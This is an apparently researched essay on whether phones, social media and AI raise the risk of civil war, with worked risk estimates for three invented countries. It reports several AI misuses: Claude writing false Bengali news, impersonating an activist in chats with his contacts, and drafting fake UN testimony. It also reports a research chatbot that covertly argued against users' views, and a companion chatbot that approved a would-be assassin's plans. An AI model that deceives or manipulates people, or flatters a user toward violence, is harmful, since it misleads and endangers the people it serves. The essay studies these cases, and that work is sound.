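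### Why phones went with more violence in Africa and less in Iraq

In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each about 55 kilometres across. They checked which squares had mobile phone coverage in 2007 and which had deadly organised violence in 2008. More than a third had coverage, and 3.3 per cent had violence. After allowing for population, income, mountains, earlier conflict and distance from the capital, they estimated that coverage raised an average square's chance of violence from about 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. When they compared squares only with others in the same country, they estimated that coverage nearly quadrupled the chance.

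Pierskalla and Hollenbach attribute this to easier coordination among rebels. Rebel units are often scattered over a wide area, and each fighter is tempted to let others take the risks. With phones, commanders can time attacks, warn of approaching soldiers and check that everyone is doing their part. Charles Taylor reportedly controlled his commanders this way during Liberia's civil war.

But these records of violence rely heavily on news reports, and journalists may hear of an attack only if somebody nearby can phone them. Suppose that 15 out of every 1,000 squares have violence, whether or not they have phone coverage. If journalists hear of all 15 where there is coverage but only 10 where there is none, the data will wrongly show that violence is 50 per cent more common in squares with coverage.

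Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested for reporting bias in Afghanistan, where military records covered almost every insurgent attack. Attacks in places with mobile coverage were more likely to reach the international news. Phones appeared to increase violence when Weidmann used only the attacks in the news, but not when he used the full military records. In the African data, the link with phones weakened for deadlier attacks, which journalists would probably have heard about anyway.

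Pierskalla and Hollenbach had anticipated this problem, and found that the link between phones and violence was weaker far from capital cities, where gaps in reporting should have made it stronger. *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence* also found that access to communications improved reports of African violence only very slightly between 2008 and 2010. However, it judged reports by how precisely they dated events, which doesn't measure how many attacks went unreported. Bailard (2015) compared ethnic groups instead of squares and again linked phones to violence, but found only mixed support for the proposed explanations. Phones probably did help some African rebels, but less than the original estimates suggest.

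Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found the opposite effect in Iraq. They matched the opening dates of 2,416 phone towers to military records of 168,730 insurgent attacks between 2004 and 2009. Some towers brought coverage to new areas, while others added capacity where phones already worked. Attacks fell only around towers that brought substantial new coverage, by about 40 per cent of the average level. This suggests that the drop did not occur just because companies built towers where they expected calm, since attacks should then have fallen around both kinds of tower. Even roadside bombings became less common, although insurgents could use phones to set off the bombs.

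Shapiro and Weidmann's results suggest that informants were an important reason attacks fell. The American-led coalition advertised a telephone tip line in Baghdad as a way to "fight the war in secret", and people could call it from mobile phones without being seen talking to a soldier. US forces also tracked phones to find insurgent leaders. Because leaders move around, tracking them should reduce attacks across a whole district, but not especially near a new tower. Attacks fell both across districts and near the towers, as they would if local people were passing on information.

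The findings from Africa and Iraq can both be right if governments differ in what they can do with a tip. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, express this in a model:

p = γ × (i + e)

Here p is the chance that the government controls an area, i is the information it gets from residents, e is what it learns from intercepted calls and other sources, and γ is its ability to act on what it knows. All are on a scale from 0 to 1, and i and e together cannot exceed 1. Suppose e is 0.2. If γ is 0.9, the government's chance of control rises from 18 to 90 per cent when residents go from telling it nothing to telling it everything. If γ is 0.1, the same change raises it only from 2 to 10 per cent.

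Rebels in the model keep their violence just below the level at which residents would start to inform on them. Phones make informing safer, so residents will tolerate less violence before they inform. The rebels then have to hold back, so violence can fall even if hardly anyone reports them.

American troops gave Iraq's government an unusually high γ. Many African governments cannot send soldiers when a tip comes in, so rebels there gain from better coordination and run little extra risk. Shapiro and Siegel warn that their model does not suit very weak states such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, so it explains the African results only loosely. They also suggest that phones may raise the chance that an area has any violence, but reduce the amount where fighting is already under way.

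Insurgents have disagreed about whether phones help them. In Iraq, they spared the mobile network and threatened companies that were slow to build towers. Given Shapiro and Weidmann's results, this looks like a mistake. The Taliban made Afghan companies switch off their towers at night so that villagers could not call the army.

There is much less evidence on mobile internet than on calls and text messages. In a thesis on Afghanistan, Arslan argues that 3G networks can help rebels with propaganda, training and intelligence. But he also argues that a government that controls phone companies can watch its opponents and make it harder for them to mobilise. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on the government, as it did with ordinary phones.

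### Social media in Germany, Myanmar and Ethiopia

The strongest causal evidence on social media and violence comes from Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2020) found that when hostility to refugees rose on Facebook, attacks on refugees increased more in towns with heavy social media use than in similar towns with lighter use. An earlier version of their work covered 3,335 attacks over two years, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Did Facebook fuel Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany?* (2018).

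Hostile posts might have reflected anger that would have led to attacks anyway. Müller and Schwarz therefore examined periods when Facebook or local internet connections failed. An outage stops people from seeing posts without making them less angry about refugees. The link between posts and attacks largely disappeared during these outages, which suggests that the posts themselves were a cause. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) found in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* that a German law on removing hateful posts reduced such attacks in towns with more far-right Facebook users.

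These were hate crimes in a country with capable police and no rebel army. They show that social media can spread violence against a minority, but provide little evidence that it can start a rebellion.

The violence in Myanmar was far worse, though the evidence that social media helped cause it is far weaker. From August 2017 the army killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. UN investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where most users saw Facebook as the whole internet. Military personnel had spread anti-Muslim rumours through pages that hid their identity. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence.

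The UN investigators did not estimate how much of the violence these posts had caused, and they called for an independent study of that question. The army had already driven out large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, before Facebook existed, so it did not need Facebook to carry out the 2017 campaign. Posts may still have made that campaign more popular or drawn more civilians into it.

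War broke out in Ethiopia between the federal government and Tigrayan forces in November 2020. Amnesty International concluded in 2023 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans by letting hateful posts spread. Its report describes how gunmen shot and killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home in November 2021, after Facebook posts had accused him of crimes and revealed where to find him. RTLM had similarly broadcast the names and hiding places of Tutsi, and attackers then went after them.

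A post that helps killers find one victim is serious, but it is not evidence that Facebook caused the war. Armies can fight long and brutal wars among people who are offline. The Ethiopian government had cut off phones and the internet in most of Tigray, where soldiers committed some of the worst massacres. Sudan had three nationwide internet shutdowns in 2025 as each side in its civil war tried to control the story, according to ADF Magazine's *Internet Shutdowns Spread in Africa* (2026).

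### Does disliking opponents lead to violence?

Many people fear that media will push a country towards civil war by making its political or ethnic camps hate each other. For that to happen, media would have to increase dislike, and dislike would have to increase violence.

Some media increase hostility. Danning cites a study in which Croatian villages with better reception of Serbian radio gave more support to extreme nationalist parties. The evidence on social media is more mixed. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The participants' opinions on policy became less polarised, but their dislike of the other party did not clearly fall.

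In Bosnia, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues asked people to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Afterwards, those who left had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed. The effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed their area was, perhaps because some people rarely met members of other groups except online. A few weeks without Facebook cannot undo years of using it, so neither experiment rules out a slower effect.

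The link between dislike and violence is weaker than many people assume. Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested three exercises, such as correcting false beliefs about the other party's supporters, on 8,385 people. All three reduced Americans' dislike of the other party, but the study found no convincing evidence that they reduced support for political violence. Surveys also tend to exaggerate that support. When Sean Westwood and colleagues used clearer questions and accounted for inattentive respondents, their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent in earlier surveys. Even 2.9 per cent would be millions of Americans, almost none of whom ever attack anyone.

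Even in Rwanda, perpetrators had motives besides hatred. Those in Straus's survey also mentioned threats from other Hutu, obedience, fear of the advancing rebels and the hope of loot. RTLM listeners held more hostile views of Tutsi, but they may have chosen the station because they already held those views. Danning points out that violence can also cause hostility, because people attacked as members of a group start to identify with it more strongly.

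Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's polarisation index depends only on group sizes, so it cannot show whether dislike between groups makes civil war more likely. Dislike may still raise the risk indirectly, because voters who loathe the other side may forgive their own leaders for excluding it from power. Exclusion is much more firmly linked to rebellion than dislike is.

### Conditions that recur

In all the worst cases, an armed organisation was ready to act. Rwanda had militias down to the village level, Myanmar had its army, and Ethiopia had several armies at war. Germany had no such organisation, and the violence there consisted of scattered attacks.

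Official backing also changes what a message means to its audience. RTLM made clear that the government would not punish people who killed Tutsi and would treat Hutu who refused as accomplices of the enemy, so even listeners who hated nobody had reason to join in. The same words from a banned station would have had much less influence, because anyone who acted on them would have risked prison.

Propaganda is harder to check when people have few other sources of news. Rwanda had at least 30 independent newspapers, but many villagers could not read them. On the morning after the president's assassination, the state station played classical music while RTLM reported the news. Rwandans could also pick up the BBC, so they had some alternatives. The bigger problem was RTLM's popularity when people most wanted information.

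These conditions describe the known cases well, but they cannot show how likely violence is, because researchers mostly study hateful media where mass violence followed and seldom study the stations and websites whose audiences did not become violent.

The 50 per cent increase in the African phone study is in the chance of a violent event in one small area in one year, often in countries that already had rebels, and it is probably too high even for that. It would also be a mistake to raise a country's starting risk of civil war by that much. In a peaceful country with no armed organisation, an assessor can expect a new medium to bring more protests and hate crimes, but should leave the estimate for civil war almost unchanged. Where rebels are active, a modest increase is reasonable if the government cannot protect informants or respond to their tips. If it can do both, the new medium may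 lower the risk.

Information and income shocks may also reinforce each other. The economists Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied protests across Africa between 1998 and 2012 and found that mobile phones increased them during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose by taking part. Protest is very different from civil war, but an assessor who expects job losses and a new medium to arrive in the same years should estimate their effects together.

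## Judging what AI adds to propaganda, rumour and recruitment

Until recently, propagandists needed people to write their messages, translate them and answer anyone who replied. AI can now do this cheaply and in many languages. It can also imitate a politician's voice, run accounts that pass for those of ordinary citizens and hold a private conversation with each person a campaign wants to persuade. An assessor has to judge how much these abilities add to the effects of radio, phones and social media. Those effects seem small where no armed organisation exists.

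### Cheap messages and scarce audiences

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how one person in Bangladesh used the company's model, Claude, to write at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in Bengali. The stories favoured the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and were intended for livestreams to rural supporters who read little. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no sign that they had spread further. In Kenya, someone had Claude write political posts in batches of 50, meant to look like spontaneous comments. Anthropic judged that the posts failed to reach real people.

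Anthropic can see what people ask its model to write, but not whether readers believe it, and the operations it misses may be more successful than those it catches. Even so, these cases suggest that attracting an audience is harder than producing messages. The Rwandan radio station RTLM needed only a few presenters because people already liked it.

### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can persuade people. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9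 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised donations to a children's charity by about 7 pence per person, and AI raised them by 21 pence.

AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Opinions moved further in conversations with more checkable claims, apparently whether or not the claims were true. People mostly could not tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate.

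Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a campaign got one adult in ten to have such a conversation, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points months later.

Other experiments found that AI persuades well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In an American trial described by PsyPost, a six-minute chat moved support for presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100.

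In all these experiments, researchers arranged the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the payment.

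Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the effect of covert persuasion was statistically significant but about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

Forty per cent of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that among people who did receive a covert argument because of the experiment, the effect was still only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

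A company could train a model to argue harder than this one did, but users would be more likely to notice. The results also come from a peaceful country and a subject few people feel strongly about, so they are only a rough guide to what a chatbot could do during a civil war.

### Why a changed opinion is far from taking up arms

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tried to change what people did as well as what they thought. In their second experiment, talking to an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already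 sympathised with the cause.

Joining an armed group demands far more than signing a petition, which takes a minute and requires no sacrifice. A fighter has to leave home, risk death and keep choosing to stay, and the group has to be willing to accept, feed and arm the newcomer. Even the increase in charitable giving had disappeared about four and a half months later, when researchers offered people another chance to donate.

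These experiments can't rule out a rare but dangerous effect. If AI persuaded one adult in 20,000 to join a rebel group, a country of 10 million adults would supply 500 fighters, enough for a small insurgency. An experiment with 20,000 people would be expected to include only one such recruit, and no researcher could ethically run it. The petition result is also less reassuring than it looks, because recruiters mostly need to get people who already sympathise to act.

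Armed groups have started to use AI in their propaganda. After the attack on a Russian concert hall in March 2024, Islamic State supporters spread AI-made videos to attract recruits, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). They have also circulated fake audio of the group's leaders in several languages. The article includes no figures on how many people joined as a result.

Private conversations could be more useful to recruiters than videos. Anthropic found that people it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had told Claude to impersonate a real activist. Claude studied about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then chatted with his contacts, who apparently did not know they weren't talking to him. It is unclear whether the chats changed what any of them did.

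Governments can do the same to armed groups. In another case, an operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur fighters, and offered them money for information. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. If police can run hundreds of convincing fake recruiters, real recruiters will find it harder to win trust online. Armed groups may then rely even more on relatives, friends and local leaders, as the militias in Rwanda did.

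### Sudan

The war between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, began in April 2023 after a long dispute over merging the two. AI had no evident part in starting it, but both sides have since spread false content. The French research institute Ifri (2026) points out that the lack of reporting from the field makes such content easier to spread.

In late October 2025, the RSF captured the city of El Fasher. UN investigators later concluded that its conduct there bore the "hallmarks of genocide". *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* (2026) identifies about 19,000 automated or closely coordinated accounts on X that defended the RSF in the following weeks, with hashtags such as "Life Returns to El Fasher". Around 95 per cent of the accounts studied did not interact with anyone. They still repeatedly got their hashtags onto trending lists, which depends more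 on bulk posting than on AI.

A separate network relied much more on AI. It had about 50 invented personas that replied to journalists, activists and ordinary users, blaming the army for Sudan's suffering and praising the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Together they wrote about 30 posts a day for three months and got roughly 137,000 views, or about 50 per post. Many real users accused them of being bots.

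The main danger may be confusion rather than persuasion. *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* argues that a flood of posts during a massacre can confuse people about who is responsible, weaken warnings and delay outside help. This could plausibly raise the death toll, but the evidence shows only that the posts existed, not that they delayed help. Anthropic describes another attempt to influence outsiders, which it links with high confidence to UAE officials. The operator ran about 300 fake accounts and used Claude to write testimony for two supposedly independent speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony was ever delivered.

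Convincing false recordings seem to have become more common as Sudan's war has gone on. In African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan*, the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports said they had found AI-made audio attributed to public figures, but no significant rise in deepfakes over the previous six months. After El Fasher fell, the fact-checking site Misbar (2025) examined a wave of videos that were probably AI-made. But EBU's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content as massacre brings devastation* also describes footage that was misrepresented, which takes only a false caption.

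### The Sahel

In Mali, the government and its Russian allies are fighting JNIM, a jihadist group linked to al-Qaeda, and the FLA, a separatist movement in the north. Africanews' *Mali’s information war is increasingly being shaped by AI* (2026) summarises a study by the Timbuktu Institute think tank on how each side uses AI. JNIM's use is "still limited", though it released AI-generated posters in June 2026. TikTok accounts linked to the FLA present AI-generated characters as real supporters.

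The most sophisticated users of AI for propaganda are Russia and its Africa Corps, which fights alongside the Malian army. allAfrica reports that some of the content studied shows Malian forces defeating the rebels and has attracted nearly five million views. FPRI's *Burkina Faso* (2025) describes how millions of people in that neighbouring country have seen deepfakes glorifying the military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, while jihadists have attacked major towns. Opponents of the region's military rulers use similar methods. Since late 2025, a network of fake news outlets has been trying to discredit the governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger.

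So far, governments and their foreign backers seem to have used AI more than the strongest rebel group, JNIM, which became a serious threat with hardly any help from it. Propaganda about imaginary victories might protect a military government from a coup, but it could also prolong a war by hiding how badly the fighting is going.

AI may also help governments find rebels. A consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. In Shapiro and Siegel's model, such a system would help the government learn more from intercepted calls but would not increase its ability to send soldiers in response.

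Nobody appears to have measured whether AI propaganda has increased or reduced violence in Sudan or the Sahel. View counts cannot show this, partly because people may watch such videos out of existing support for one side. A convincing study would need a natural experiment like those provided by Rwanda's hills or Germany's internet outages.

### Doubt about true evidence

Once people know that AI can fake a recording, they can dismiss a real one as fake. When the RSF's commander appeared on video after rumours of his death, a prominent supporter of the army claimed that the footage showed an AI-generated figure or a body double, according to Sudan Tribune (2026). A politician aligned with the RSF similarly dismissed images of the El Fasher massacre as mostly AI-generated, altered or taken from other wars (Sidahmed, 2025).

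Perpetrators denied atrocities long before AI, and it is unclear how many more people believe them now. But Alimardani and Rigot argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026) that AI lets every side in a war cast lasting doubt on documented facts. This could make wars harder to end, because a ceasefire is easier to keep if each side can prove that the other has broken it. If a genuine video of an attack no longer convinces mediators, the attacker risks less by cheating, and both sides have less reason to sign.

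### Chatbots that agree with an aggrieved user

A chatbot could also encourage violence without anyone intending it to, by agreeing with whatever an angry user says. In 2021, a 19-year-old with a crossbow entered the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion, which responded approvingly when he said he was an assassin. But he was also psychotic, and seems to have had the idea before he started using the chatbot. The case suggests that a chatbot can encourage a lone attacker, but it doesn't show that one can create an organised group.

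Experimental evidence gives little support to the idea that an AI's agreement hardens political opinions. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. They found that the AI could make people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that it could make them more confident. This is only mildly reassuring, because a few conversations about housing are very different from months of nightly talk with a lonely person who wants revenge.

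Small Wars Journal's *The Grievance Economy* (2026) argues that as AI causes job losses, social media algorithms will lead the newly unemployed to communities that share their anger. Income and information shocks could plausibly reinforce each other in this way, but the article gives no example of this leading to organised violence.

AI can also calm people down. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, slightly more than the open conversation in their own study shifted opinion. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people felt less hostile towards the other side when they thought an opposing message came from AI. AI translation helps propagandists, but it also lets fact-checkers and aid workers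 read threats in languages that none of their colleagues speak.

Like covert propaganda, these benefits depend on reaching people. People in the trials talked to the AI because researchers asked them to, but someone who believes that a neighbouring group is planning a massacre may never ask a chatbot whether it is true. Other experiments have shown that AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so its effect depends heavily on who controls the system.

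### Coups, disputed elections and ethnic killings

A false message can do harm even if people soon stop believing it, because they may act on it before it is corrected. Sudan Tribune describes a family that fled its home because of false rumours. Robbers took the mother's medical supplies on the way, and she died of complications from diabetes.

During a coup, soldiers often wait to see which side is winning. A fake recording of a general surrendering could persuade a few units to change sides before the general can deny it. ADF Magazine reports that deepfake videos urged people in Burkina Faso to support Traoré's takeover, though he had already seized power.

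Doubt about a real recording can be dangerous too. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke in 2018 and then looked so stiff in his New Year address that some opponents called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers seized the state radio station and said the address had increased their doubts about his ability to govern. Their coup failed within hours. Analysts found no sign that anyone had altered the video. Bongo's illness was real, so the soldiers might have acted even if nobody had called the video a deepfake.

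After a close election, a fake recording of an official ordering fraud could bring crowds onto the streets long before a court rules on the result. After an ethnic killing, a false video about who was responsible could lead to revenge the same night. Rumours have always had these effects without AI, but a fake recording in a familiar voice may convince people who would ignore a rumour.

An assessor can calculate the added risk in the same way as for unrest. Suppose a fragile country has a 20 per cent chance of a serious crisis each year, and each crisis has a 5 per cent chance of becoming an internal armed conflict. The yearly risk of conflict from such crises is then 1 per cent. If false recordings raised the chance of escalation from 5 to 6 per cent, they would add 0.2 percentage points to that risk. In a stable country with a 2 per cent chance of a crisis and a 1 per cent chance of escalation,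 the same one-fifth increase would add only 0.004 points. These rates are illustrative, since no study has measured how much a false recording changes the chance of escalation.

An assessor can therefore leave the estimated risk of civil war almost unchanged for a peaceful country, even if AI-made propaganda is everywhere. A modest increase is reasonable where armed factions already distrust each other and a crisis, such as a disputed succession, is likely. The increase should be larger if there is no broadcaster, election monitor or local leader whom both sides would believe during the crisis.

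## Combining the steps into an estimate for a country

The calculation below combines the separate channels into one estimate for each of three invented countries: a poor state that shuts an ethnic minority out of government, a middle-income country that depends on call centres and other outsourcing, and a rich democracy. Their starting risks of civil war are 1.9, 1.1 and 0.1 per cent a year, based on the 2002 draft by Fearon and Laitin. These figures are for countries that are typical in everything except income. The 1.9 per cent therefore makes no special allowance for the excluded minority, and an assessor would raise it for a real country.

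### A severe income shock

Suppose AI does as much economic damage in each country as a one-standard-deviation fall in farm prices over three years. Ciccone found that a rise of that size lowers the yearly risk of a civil war starting by about 30 per cent. If a fall raises the risk by the same percentage, it goes from 1.9 to about 2.5 per cent in the poor state, from 1.1 to 1.4 per cent in the outsourcing economy and from 0.1 to 0.13 per cent in the rich democracy.

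The table shows these increases in percentage points, along with results for other effect sizes. The last column shows how many extra wars to expect if the same thing happened in 40 poor states at once.

| Increase in yearly risk | Poor state | Outsourcing economy | Rich democracy | Extra wars a year in 40 poor states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the estimate (15%) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.015 | 0.11 |
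| Ciccone's estimate (30%) | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Double the estimate (60%) | 1.14 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Lasting change in the state (120%) | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

With Ciccone's estimate, the expected number of new civil wars among the 40 poor states in the year of the shock rises from 0.76 to about one. If wars break out independently, the chance of at least one rises from 54 to 63 per cent. An average of about 2.2 civil wars began each year worldwide between 1945 and 1999, and the number varied a lot, so nobody could tell from one year's count whether the shock had made any difference.

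Ciccone compares each year's prices with those three years earlier, so a single permanent fall in prices raises the estimated risk for only three years. Over those three years, the poor state's chance of a new civil war would be 7.2 per cent instead of 5.6 per cent. AI might not follow this pattern, because it could bring a new shock every year as it improves.

These figures also assume that the shock happens. If an assessor puts the chance of such a severe loss at one in five, the expected increase for the poor state is only about 0.1 percentage points.

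The range from zero to double reflects uncertainty in the estimates. The margin of error on Ciccone's main result runs from almost no effect to about 60 per cent, and the estimate for sub-Saharan Africa since 1980 is also around 60 per cent. But the effect in the full sample from 1957 to 2007 is practically zero when the export weights change over time.

The estimate also assumes that the effect is proportional to the starting risk. Ciccone's statistical model is linear, so it estimates the same change for every country, about 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. Using that figure instead makes no difference for the poor state, but it would raise the rich democracy's risk from 0.1 to about 0.65 per cent. That is hard to believe, and Ciccone's data include no rich countries. A proportional increase is more plausible, but nobody has tested it on rich countries.

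For the poor state, the 30 per cent increase is reasonable if an armed group already recruits among the people who would lose income. If the outsourcing economy has no such group and the losses fall on office workers in its cities, zero is a better central estimate and 0.3 points is a high one. In the rich democracy, even the doubled effect is smaller than the uncertainty about the starting risk.

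### A lasting change in the state

AI could also change how a government works, for instance by letting it fund itself with taxes from a few companies. Oil is the closest precedent. Fearon and Laitin argue that rulers with oil money have less need for officials who can collect taxes throughout the country. The state is then weaker than one would expect from its income, and control of it is worth more.

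In Fearon and Laitin's draft, a typical country has a 9.2 per cent chance of a civil war starting within ten years, compared with 19.1 per cent if it is an oil exporter. The oil exporter's yearly chance is about 2.2 times as high, which gives the last row of the table. Because the change is lasting, the extra risk adds up over the years, and the poor state's chance of a new civil war within ten years would rise from about 18 to 35 per cent.

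This effect is much larger than that of the income shock, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from comparing different countries. The estimate also depends on which list of wars is used. Across the lists in Fearon and Laitin's published article, the odds of civil war onset for oil exporters range from 1.7 to 3.6 times those for other countries.

Even the direction of AI's effect on the risk is uncertain. Ciccone cites a study of 132 countries in which higher oil prices worsened conflict in countries with onshore oil but reduced it in countries with offshore oil. A likely reason is that rebels can more easily attack or extort onshore oil fields, while the government earns money from both kinds. Software revenue may be more like offshore oil, so an assessor should also consider a case in which AI revenue strengthens the state and lowers the risk.

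### Why some channels have no multiplier

The table has no row for propaganda or for rivalry within the elite. To calculate a multiplier, researchers would need to measure the size of a shock and how many more civil wars began because of it. The best studies of the information channel measure other outcomes, such as the number of people prosecuted for the Rwandan genocide or of attacks on refugees in Germany, so an assessor can't multiply a 1.9 per cent risk of civil war by their results.

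Powell and Roessler studied the onset of armed conflict, but their figures apply to rulers who create rival armed forces or purge their allies. Nobody has measured how much AI raises the chance that a ruler will do either.

Researchers who study climate and conflict have faced a similar problem, though with much more data. *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues 2019) collected the judgements of experts from several disciplines. Each expert gave a day-long interview, and the group then met for two days (Mach, Adger and colleagues 2020, *Directions for Research on Climate and Conflict*). The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They agreed that other causes mattered much more, and that it was still unclear how climate affects conflict.

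For the information channel, a fair guess is that AI adds 0 to 0.1 points to the poor state's yearly risk of civil war, although the rates behind this range are illustrative. In the earlier example of a fragile country, false recordings added 0.2 points to the yearly risk of an internal armed conflict. If half of such conflicts become civil wars, the yearly risk of civil war rises by 0.1 points. For the other two countries, the effect is probably close to zero.

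The elite channel is better described in words than as a number, such as "little added risk unless the president is building a separate armed force or has just purged an ally". If either is already true for reasons unrelated to AI, the assessor should raise the starting risk rather than the added risk.

### Ranking the channels

According to the Planetary Security Initiative (2019), the climate experts judged low socioeconomic development, weak states, inequality between groups and recent violence to be the most influential causes of conflict. They ranked climate among the least influential and considered its effect the most uncertain.

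The next table ranks AI's channels in a similar way, from 1 (strongest evidence or largest possible effect) to 5 (weakest or smallest). The rankings are judgements and cover only the onset of civil war.

| Channel | Evidence | Size | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost income | 1 | 3 | Natural experiments exist, but they disagree about onset |
| AI wealth and the state | 2 | 1 | Oil exporters have about twice the risk, but AI revenue may work differently |
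| Rivals who command soldiers | 3 | 2 | Purges and rival forces are dangerous, but AI's influence on them is speculative |
| Propaganda, rumour and recruitment | 4 | 4 | Good evidence covers other violence, with very little on onset |
| Protest by displaced workers and professionals | 5 | 5 | Lost work can cause riots, but few riots grow into wars |

Lost income has the best evidence, partly because prices are easy to measure. Blair and colleagues combined 46 natural experiments on commodity prices, but no comparable set exists for purges or presidential guards. An estimate based only on lost income would leave out the two channels that could matter most.

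The estimate is also more useful for comparing countries than for predicting war in a particular year. Mach and colleagues point out that existing models identify vulnerable states better than they predict when violence will break out.

### Common errors

An assessor can easily count one cause twice. Ciccone's 30 per cent already includes the effects of lower wages and lower tax revenue, because falling farm prices reduce both. When people lose their jobs to AI, the government also loses their taxes, so an assessor might add 30 per cent for lost wages and another 30 per cent for a weaker state, which would wrongly put the poor state's risk at 3.2 per cent. One way to catch this error is to apply the same method to every country in a past year and add up the risks. If the total is six new civil wars when about two a year began, the method is probably counting something twice.

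Another error is to treat odds as probabilities. Fearon and Laitin report many of their results as changes in odds, and for a small yearly risk the difference is trivial. Doubling the odds raises a 1.9 per cent risk to 3.7 per cent, while doubling the probability raises it to 3.8 per cent. The error becomes serious when someone applies the multiplier to a ten-year chance. A country with a 5 per cent yearly risk has a 40 per cent chance of a civil war starting within ten years. Doubling its yearly odds raises that chance to 63 per cent. Doubling the ten-year chance directly would give 80 per cent, and if that chance had been 60 per cent, it would give an impossible 120 per cent.

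The calculation for the three countries mixes two definitions of civil war, since Fearon and Laitin count deaths over a whole conflict and Ciccone counts them by calendar year. Combining them assumes that an income shock raises the risk of civil war by the same proportion under either definition. This assumption has some support, because Fearon and Laitin's results barely changed when they stopped counting the 30 conflicts that had killed fewer than 5,000 people. Relative effects may therefore carry over between definitions better than the risks themselves. If a country's starting risk jumps when the assessor switches to another source, though nothing in the country has changed, the sources may be using different definitions.

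If every scenario in an assessment raises the risk, the assessor has probably ignored the gains from AI. Suppose better farm advice raised incomes in the poor state by as much as the severe shock would lower them. By the same reasoning, the state's risk would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3 per cent. With a one-in-five chance of the loss and a one-in-ten chance of the gain, the expected increase in risk is 0.06 percentage points, about half the expected increase from the loss alone.

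### Effects beyond the country

A civil war can also cause harm abroad, which a national estimate leaves out. Kempkey and colleagues argue that as AI advances, smaller wars, including civil wars, could worsen the dangers of war between great powers, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI.

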